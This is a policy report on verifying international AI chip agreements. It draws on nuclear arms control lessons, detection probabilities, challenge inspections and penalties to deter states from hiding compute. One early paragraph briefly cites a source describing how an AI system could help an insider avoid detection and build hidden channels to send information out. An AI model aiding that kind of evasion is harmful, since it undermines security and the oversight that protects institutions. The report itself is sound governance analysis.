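Little is public about how closely intelligence agencies watch foreign AI computing. In October 2026, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Megaspeed is the Singapore company whose chip imports exceeded the number that NVIDIA found at its sites. The report suggests that American agencies follow at least some people in the chip trade, but it does not show whether they could find a hidden data center.

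AI may both help and hinder the use of human sources. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, expects AI to make technical spying cheap, flood the world with disinformation and perhaps weaken the security of electronic communications. It argues that human sources will therefore become more important, but warns that security services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, which would make those sources harder to meet. *I'm Sorry Dave* describes how an AI system could help an insider avoid detection and create hidden channels for sending information out.

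Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, which have decades of experience. If an international body did the spying, states would face a new intelligence risk, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on other countries' stronger ones. A third country might trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each has its own reasons to catch the other in a violation.

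Other governments have limited trust in an intelligence agency's accusations because agencies can rarely show all their evidence. If the United States played a recording of a call about a secret cluster, China would know which line was insecure and stop using it. A copy of an internal document might identify the person who leaked it. Without such details, other governments would have to take the accusation on faith, and they may suspect that a rival invented or exaggerated it.

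The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends heavily on solving this problem, because its central technical body would get its key intelligence from member states. The body would have to keep the material secret and convince each intelligence service that sharing posed minimal risk to the service's methods. A service could also share only a site's address and let inspectors gather evidence they can show to everyone. Even then, the suspected state might work out who knew the address, so the service would have to decide whether finding one hidden site was worth risking a source who could reveal others.

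## What arms control shows about undeclared sites

Nuclear inspectors have faced the problem of undeclared sites for about 50 years. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, check their nuclear material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case of a state trying to divert a significant amount of material from a plant under inspection. But inspectors repeatedly missed plants that states had not declared, including ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

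This fits the weakest-link argument, since the countries that cheated avoided the plants that inspectors watched. Baker adds that all of these programs were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. But discovery doesn't always stop a program. Early inspections in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but it later left the treaty and built a bomb.

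The record would also omit any program that stayed secret. Baker thinks there are probably few of these, because nuclear weapons bring deterrence and prestige only if other states know about them. This argument is weaker for AI, because a state could benefit from a model it never revealed.

### Why inspectors missed undeclared plants

States report how much uranium and plutonium they have and where they keep it. Inspectors count and weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras so they don't have to recount everything. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection. Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

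Baker collects experts' explanations of why the original system did not also search for secret plants. Negotiators assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report such plants, an assumption that Iraq proved wrong. They also assumed that most states could not build a complete nuclear industry on their own. They thought that states would refuse inspections of undeclared places, and they knew of no good method for finding hidden plants.

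### How hidden programs came to light

Iraq's secret nuclear program went undetected for a decade, according to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004). Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022) describes a second, complete set of nuclear facilities near the ones inspectors visited. David Kay, who led some of the first inspections after the Gulf War, estimated that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had taken part, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. At the highest leak rate Grimes derived from American secrets, a group of 27,000 would almost certainly leak within a year. Yet the IAEA recalls press speculation but no hard information before the war. Many of the workers may not have known what they were building, and a leak helps inspectors only if it reaches them in a form they can check.

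Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed the program. The ceasefire gave inspectors such wide powers that one of them later described "dream conditions for verification" in PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*. Iraq still tried to mislead them. Its revised declaration that spring was reasonably accurate about its known civilian facilities but left out the sites it had built for the weapons program. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq released much of what it had hidden about its centrifuges and bomb design only after a senior general, Hussein Kamel, left the country in August 1995. A document in the archive of the Acronym Institute reports that no key nuclear disarmament issues remained by December 1998, more than seven years after Iraq's defeat.

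Outsiders discovered Iran's plants sooner, while Iran was still building them. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, though Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA. In 2009 Iran told the IAEA about Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, reportedly because it had learned that Western intelligence knew about it. Israeli agents obtained evidence of earlier work on January 31, 2018, when they broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs from Iran's nuclear archive, according to FDD (2019), an advocacy think tank in Washington.

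Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor, Syria, in 2007, and Western agencies told the IAEA about it only afterward. Four years later the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Syria gave inspectors full access only in August 2026, after Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen. The inspectors confirmed that it had been a reactor, and Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that it could have produced material for weapons. Assad's government had also failed to report a fuel factory and a storage site, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

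The storage site is the closest parallel to a warehouse of unused chips. Inspectors found 73 tonnes of uranium metal at a place that Syria did not reveal to the IAEA until July 2026, according to Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật* (2026). Israel may have known about it earlier, since its air force bombed the entrances to what seems to be the same site soon after Assad fell in late 2024. But inspectors saw the uranium only when a new government chose to show it to them, 19 years after the attack on the reactor.

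The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program for even longer. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectorate, and then expanded the program, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. Western governments learned much of what they knew from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Much of the equipment could also make vaccines and other lawful products, so a building's exterior revealed little about its purpose. The same difficulty arises with AI chips, which also have both lawful and prohibited uses.

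Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the war. The agency's routine checks did not lead it to the facilities in any of the four. The sample is small, and almost all of it comes from states where the stronger rules written after Iraq were not in force.

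### What the Additional Protocol changed

The discovery in Iraq led the IAEA to use powers it had neglected, such as environmental sampling, in which an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material. The agency also began to use satellite images in the 1990s. It needed new agreements to gain broader powers, so in 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept.

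Under the protocol, a state has to declare other things besides its nuclear material, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, research that uses no nuclear material, and other buildings on nuclear sites. So omitting one of these sites is itself suspicious. Inspectors can visit these sites on 24 hours' notice.

Inspectors can also ask to visit almost any other place in the country, though at first they may only take environmental samples. If the samples don't settle the question, inspectors can look around and use radiation detectors. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to answer the question another way, such as by opening a neighboring site. Before the protocol, the IAEA could request a special inspection, but in practice it needed credible evidence of a violation first. It did not carry one out in Syria after the bombing.

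The best evidence that the protocol works comes from Iran, which applied it for several years. Inspectors took samples at three suspected sites, some of which other states had pointed out, and at all three found processed uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. The inspectors confirmed undeclared work that they had not discovered themselves.

Baker calls the protocol largely successful but nearly untested against secret plants. He knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for making or processing nuclear fuel while under the protocol. The protocol may have deterred such attempts, or the states that accepted it may not have wanted to cheat.

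Even with these powers, it is hard to show that a country has no hidden sites. In 2021, 132 states had both the basic agreement and the protocol in force, and for 60 of them the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed. The figure was similar before the pandemic. These unfinished evaluations suggest how long a verifier might need to reach a conclusion about AI chips, though they are not accusations against the states involved.

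### When inspectors lose access

The dispute over Syria's reactor ended only when the country's new government cooperated. The IAEA's board closed the case on September 9, 2026, 15 years after finding Syria in breach, according to Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026).

Iran shows how quickly a good estimate of a nuclear stockpile can go out of date. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent needed for a bomb. Inspectors have not been able to check this stock since. In October 2025 they were working elsewhere in Iran but could not enter Natanz, Isfahan or Fordow, according to Massoud (2025), in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*.

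A second war began in February 2026. By November the IAEA had said it could not rule out the diversion of declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but none of the other facilities. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has argued throughout the dispute that monitoring from a distance cannot replace access to the plants, and he repeated this to the UN Security Council in October.

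Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the 2025 war, but inspectors have never seen it, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors had planned to visit the day after Iran declared the plant, and that the agency still does not know its exact location. A register of AI chips could fail in the same way. If inspectors lost access for 17 months, a state could move registered chips anywhere, and inspectors could use the old register only as a starting point for their search.

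### How chips differ from nuclear material

The table compares features that affect how easily a verifier could find what a state has hidden.

| Feature | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Traces left after removal | Particles that a laboratory can identify | Nothing comparable |
| Signals in storage | Radiation, detectable at close range | None |
| Lawful owners | Relatively few | Many companies, universities and public bodies |
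| Sources | Mines and plants in many countries | Fewer than 20 factories for the leading models |
| Useful life | Decades | A few years |

If a state clears out an enrichment plant before inspectors arrive, particles collected in swipe samples may still reveal what happened there. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in about 1,250 servers, which a state could remove by truck. Inspectors might then find power lines and cooling equipment, but these would not prove that AI chips had been there, or how many. A day's notice, which is often acceptable in nuclear inspections, might therefore be too long for chips.

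An undeclared chip site is also more ambiguous than an undeclared nuclear facility. Baker points out that states generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, so finding one is strong evidence of a violation. Undeclared chips, however, might belong to a company that misunderstood the rules.

Some arms control methods also depend on detecting explosions or launches, which AI development does not produce. Radar can track missile tests, and a global network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Even with missiles, detection can be slow. The United States did not publicly accuse Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty until about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile.

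Inspectors would also have less time to find an undeclared data center. The IAEA can often space its visits months apart because making a weapon takes time. By the earlier calculation, 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in three days. A search as long as the one in Iraq would be useless against a single training run, though it could still expose a stock of chips that a state meant to keep using.

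Other differences favor the chip verifier. Baker notes that uranium sources and nuclear facilities are relatively decentralized, while the supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated. Arms control inspectors have watched a few factories closely before. American and Soviet monitors lived beside missile assembly plants in each other's countries and checked everything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Monitors at a chip factory would have to check much smaller packages, because 325 H100s are enough to matter under the draft treaty.

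Large clusters need a lot of power and cooling while they run. Cooling equipment helped inspectors confirm Syria's reactor in 2026, but by then they already knew where to dig. Chips lose much of their value within years, while Syria's uranium was still a concern after two decades.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the problems of secrecy, cost and legal authority in verifying AI chips would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. Disclosing the location of a data center, for example, has a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But these are mostly obstacles to inspecting chips that the verifier knows about. Arms control has a worse record on hidden sites, and Baker's conclusion gives little reason for optimism about them.

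Detailed declarations would also help verify AI agreements, because a state that is cheating would have to tell more specific lies, which are easier to disprove. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought barite, a mineral, to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents gave acid filtration as the purpose. Inspectors could similarly check chip declarations against shipping and power records.

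In arms control, intelligence agencies supply tips and inspectors confirm them. That division of work should also carry over to chips, but the inspectors would have to arrive before the state could empty the building.

Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that states can strengthen later. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, then all declared facilities, and gained its stronger powers after Iraq. Starting small may be the only politically realistic path, but it is riskier for chips, because every year of incomplete tracking adds chips that the verifier must later find. Baker therefore recommends giving the first system flexible powers, so that strengthening it doesn't depend on each state's separate consent, as it did with the Additional Protocol, which many states still have not accepted.

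Baker's proposal for chip accounts is the hardest to carry over from arms control. He suggests showing that no chips could have reached a hidden site, because inspectors would have noticed anyone making or moving them in secret. That works for chips made under inspection, but for chips made earlier, the verifier first needs a complete inventory. Inspectors eventually reconstructed past activity in Iraq and Syria, but by then Iraq had lost a war and Syria's government had changed.

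## Combining methods and acting on doubtful findings

Even inspectors with wide powers can't prove that a country has no hidden AI chips. A verifier can still combine several methods that each miss many sites and hope that at least one succeeds. Baker and colleagues count on this when they call their six layers "largely independent". Combining methods adds less if they fail for the same reasons.

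### What three weak methods achieve together

Suppose a verifier uses three methods to look for one hidden site that a state may be running. In this invented example, satellite and electricity searches would miss such a site 50 percent of the time, human sources 40 percent and chip accounts 60 percent. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the site is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12 percent. In the worst case, the other two methods also miss every site that human sources miss, and the combined chance of a miss is 40 percent, no better than with human sources alone.

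What the verifier can conclude from finding nothing also depends on how likely a hidden site seemed beforehand (the prior):

chance of a site after a clean search = (prior × chance of a miss) ÷ (prior × chance of a miss + 1 − prior)

With a prior of 20 percent and independent failures, this is 0.024 ÷ 0.824, or about 3 percent. If the methods fail together, it is about 9 percent. The formula assumes that a state with nothing to hide never sets off a false alarm.

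The middle row of the table shows a case between these extremes, in which there is a 25 percent chance that the state's security service is good enough to defeat all three methods. Otherwise, the methods fail independently. Each method's overall miss rate stays the same.

| How the methods fail | Chance that all three miss | Chance of a site after a clean search (prior 20%) | The same with a prior of 50% |
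|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12% | 3% | 11% |
| One service may defeat all three | 27% | 6% | 21% |
| Together | 40% | 9% | 29% |

In the middle case, adding more methods would help very little. Even with a hundred methods, the chance of missing the site would stay above 25 percent, because a good enough security service would defeat them all.

A government's prior suspicion matters just as much. A government that starts with a 20 percent suspicion would reach 90 percent confidence, the level Baker and colleagues suggest, in every row of the table, while one that starts at 50 percent would not reach it in any. Two governments could therefore see the same clean search result and disagree about whether to trust it.

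### Which methods share a weakness

A state's security service can vet the staff of a hidden site, falsify the records of domestic companies and keep inspectors away from the building. Whistleblower programs, interviews, utility data and inspections can therefore all fail at once. The three human layers are especially likely to fail together because a small, loyal staff weakens them all. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues supports separate verification by the United States and China, but both would face the same security service if they were watching a third country.

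Foreign companies' records are more independent because the state's security service doesn't control them. They fail for other reasons, such as smuggling and poor bookkeeping. Satellite images are also fairly independent of staff loyalty, although the planners who choose the staff can also choose an ordinary-looking building.

Sometimes hiding from one method makes another more effective. A state that splits its chips among many small sites is harder to catch by satellite but needs more technicians. In the example, suppose human sources miss only 20 percent of the sites that satellites miss, and 60 percent of those that satellites find. They still miss 40 percent of sites overall, but the two methods together now miss 10 percent instead of 20. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* relies on this effect. According to the paper, a secret training run under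 a strict memory limit would need tens of thousands of small sites, with technicians visiting each one.

One method can also help interpret what another finds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that methods for detecting underground construction may not show whether the digging is for a data center. Evidence of a large new power supply at the same site would make a data center more likely.

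### Models of a covert project

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has estimated how large a real covert project might be. Its Plan A scenario, released in July 2026, imagines a deal in which the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can audit. A reader's comment on *Plan A*, the group's list of questions for further research, quotes the main estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments were competent, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery.

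At 40 percent utilization, 1.5 million H100s would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 19 days. The scenario still treats a project of this size as tolerable because it would be slow compared with what the declared chips could do. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems) would go six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship applied at 1.5 percent of the computing power, progress would be about 26 times slower, with a range from 10 to 44.

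Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, reports a calculation, using that 1.5 percent, that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the hidden chips. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose before then.

The AI Futures Project admits that its team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain. The estimate also depends on keeping better algorithms away from the covert project. Plan A would let the number of declared chips grow while restricting algorithmic progress, because algorithms, unlike chips, can spread to a covert project. One commenter objected that a covert project might recreate the forbidden algorithms itself.

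*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models secret nuclear programs more abstractly. It compares the technology available for hiding a program with the technology for detecting it, and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the difference into a chance of detection. The model assumes a 50 percent chance when the two are equal. In one calculation, states attempt a secret program at a constant rate of 5 percent a year, and the detecting side improves its technology in years 3 and 7. The model is useful for showing how detection might change as both sides improve, but its numbers don't measure how easily a verifier could find AI chips.

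### Responses to a suspicion

Evidence of a hidden site will often be inconclusive. Suppose the verifier puts the chance of a hidden site at 20 percent, then learns that a shipment of chillers is missing. If such a gap in the records is four times as likely when a hidden site exists as when none does, the chance rises to 50 percent. The verifier shouldn't ignore a chance that high, but it doesn't justify a severe punishment.

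Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, roughly in order of severity. The table applies them to a suspected hidden site.

| Response | What it could achieve | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | An honest state can show where the chillers went | A cheating state learns that it is under suspicion |
| Focused investigation | More interviews, images and analysts for one place or organization | It may still find nothing conclusive |
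| More intrusive checks | Inspectors see information that the rules normally protect | An innocent state has to reveal secrets |
| Precautionary pause | The state switches off some or all of its declared clusters | The hidden site keeps running |
| Partial penalty | The state pays something before the verifier has full proof | The state may be innocent |

For clarifications, Baker and colleagues point to the permanent expert commissions that arms control agreements have used to settle misunderstandings. This works well for mistakes, but a request for clarification gives a cheating state time to load its servers onto trucks. The verifier might therefore want to watch the roads around a suspected site before asking.

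A pause would stop a state from using declared chips in a secret project, but otherwise it would mainly pressure the state to cooperate. At $2 an hour per H100, the price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, switching off a million H100s would cost about $48 million a day. An innocent state would therefore have a strong reason to open the building quickly. But a rival could abuse the rule to slow the other side's industry, which is presumably why Baker and colleagues reserve pauses for extreme cases.

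A state might commit many small violations, each too ambiguous to justify a full penalty, that together amount to a serious one. Partial penalties would make this strategy less attractive.

The parties would have to agree on these steps in advance. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that an investigation needs a fixed procedure that ends by attributing the problem to error or malice. If a state can always blame a malfunction, the threat of punishment no longer deters it, but if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. That proposal deals with declared data centers, where the verifier can check the records again. Investigating a suspected hidden site usually requires someone to visit it.

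### Challenge inspections

How much a challenge inspection settles depends mostly on how quickly inspectors arrive. Take the state with a 50 percent chance of having a hidden site. If inspectors arrive promptly and would find the chips 80 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 17 percent. If the state has a week to empty the building and inspectors would find evidence only 20 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers it only to 44 percent.

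A state may have good reasons to refuse an inspection even if it has no hidden chips. The suspected building could be a command bunker, a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency's own computer center. Inspectors might pass its location and layout to military planners at home. A company might fear that its trade secrets will leak, and a government might worry that its rival will demand repeated inspections just to collect information.

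Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is violating the rules, as in nuclear nonproliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. A refusal is weaker evidence of a hidden site if innocent states often refuse too. Suppose the chance of a hidden site is 50 percent and guilty states refuse 90 percent of the time. If innocent states refuse 30 percent of the time, a refusal raises the chance to 75 percent. For a sensitive military base, where innocent states might refuse 60 percent of the time, a refusal raises it only to 60 percent. A state that wants to hide chips therefore has a reason to put them on a military base.

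Refusing a narrower inspection would be harder to justify. Inspectors could measure the power entering a bunker and check for hidden cables and generators without seeing the equipment inside. If the bunker drew only 1 megawatt, it could not be running 10,000 H100s, which need about 10 megawatts. But it could still be running several hundred, and a meter would not detect chips in storage.

A yearly quota on inspections could prevent harassment, but it would also limit the search. If satellite and electricity data flagged 100 innocent buildings and the verifier could demand ten inspections a year, clearing them all would take a decade.

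### Paying for late declarations

If some hidden chips are likely to remain, an agreement could encourage owners to declare them by offering an amnesty to anyone who came forward within, say, six months. This might help a government that hid chips only because it expected its rival to do the same. Without an amnesty, that government would have little reason to declare them, because admitting the truth would bring the same penalty as getting caught.

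The verifier could also buy the chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China. Buying that many at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100 would cost about $20 billion, though used chips should cost less. A generous price would encourage people to smuggle or make more chips to sell to the verifier, so the verifier would have to pay only for chips that existed before the agreement, which it could check by serial number.

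Companies and private dealers are the most likely to respond to money. A government that keeps chips for a secret military project values them for what they can do, so it won't accept the market price for them. It could also declare its oldest chips under the amnesty, collect the payment and keep its best ones hidden. If the parties extended the deadline once, owners would have a reason to wait for the next extension.

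An amnesty for individuals avoids some of these problems. MIRI describes a treaty that gives incentives and a safe harbor to researchers who report secret operations. The safe harbor would matter most to people who had taken part in the operations, since they would otherwise incriminate themselves by reporting them.

### Safety margins

The agreement could include a safety margin for chips that the verifier can't find. If a certain number of chips is dangerous, the agreement could limit unmonitored declared chips to that number minus the largest stock that a state might be hiding. The next table shows this calculation for 90-day training runs.

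| Size of run considered dangerous | H100s needed | Unmonitored chips allowed if a state might hide 10,000 | If it might hide 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | None | None |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 22,500 | None |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 315,000 | 225,000 |

"None" in the table means that the hidden chips alone are enough for a dangerous run, so even a complete ban on unmonitored declared chips would not make the agreement safe. Since Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a margin is reliable only if the danger begins near 10²⁷ FLOP. The margin would also shrink as algorithms improve. If the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, 100,000 hidden H100s could do the work of today's 10²⁷ FLOP run after about 13 months of such progress.

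Lowering the training limit would not solve this problem. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP as a precaution, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the limit would already ban training new models with that much compute. A limit of 10²³ would restrict honest developers much more without stopping a state that had 10,000 hidden H100s.

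A margin of time may be more practical. Plan A accepts a hidden project as long as it stays years behind the declared ones. This standard works for an agreement meant to slow AI development or keep two rivals in balance. It works less well for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because a single hidden project could defeat the ban even if it took 15 years.

### Penalties that deter

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* borrows from cryptography the rule that a state wanting to keep its cheating secret will not cheat if the chance of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With the three independent methods from the first example, the chance of detection is 88 percent, so the penalty has to be at least 1.14 times the gain. If the methods fail together, the chance is 60 percent and the penalty has to be 1.7 times the gain.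 Shared weaknesses therefore weaken deterrence less than they weaken the verifier's confidence, and methods too weak to show that a country is complying may still persuade its leaders not to cheat.

The verifier also has to convince other governments. If it could prove only half the violations it detected, the chance of punishment would be 44 percent in the independent case, and the penalty would have to be 2.3 times the gain. The suspected state acts on its own estimate of these chances, so a secret detection method will not deter it unless it suspects the method exists.

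The draft treaty's penalties include sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project. These might deter a government that expected only a modest military or economic advantage. If a government's leaders believed that superintelligence would put them beyond punishment, only a high chance of being stopped before they succeeded would deter them. Leaders who feared losing control of such a system would be much easier to deter, because they would have little to gain from building it.
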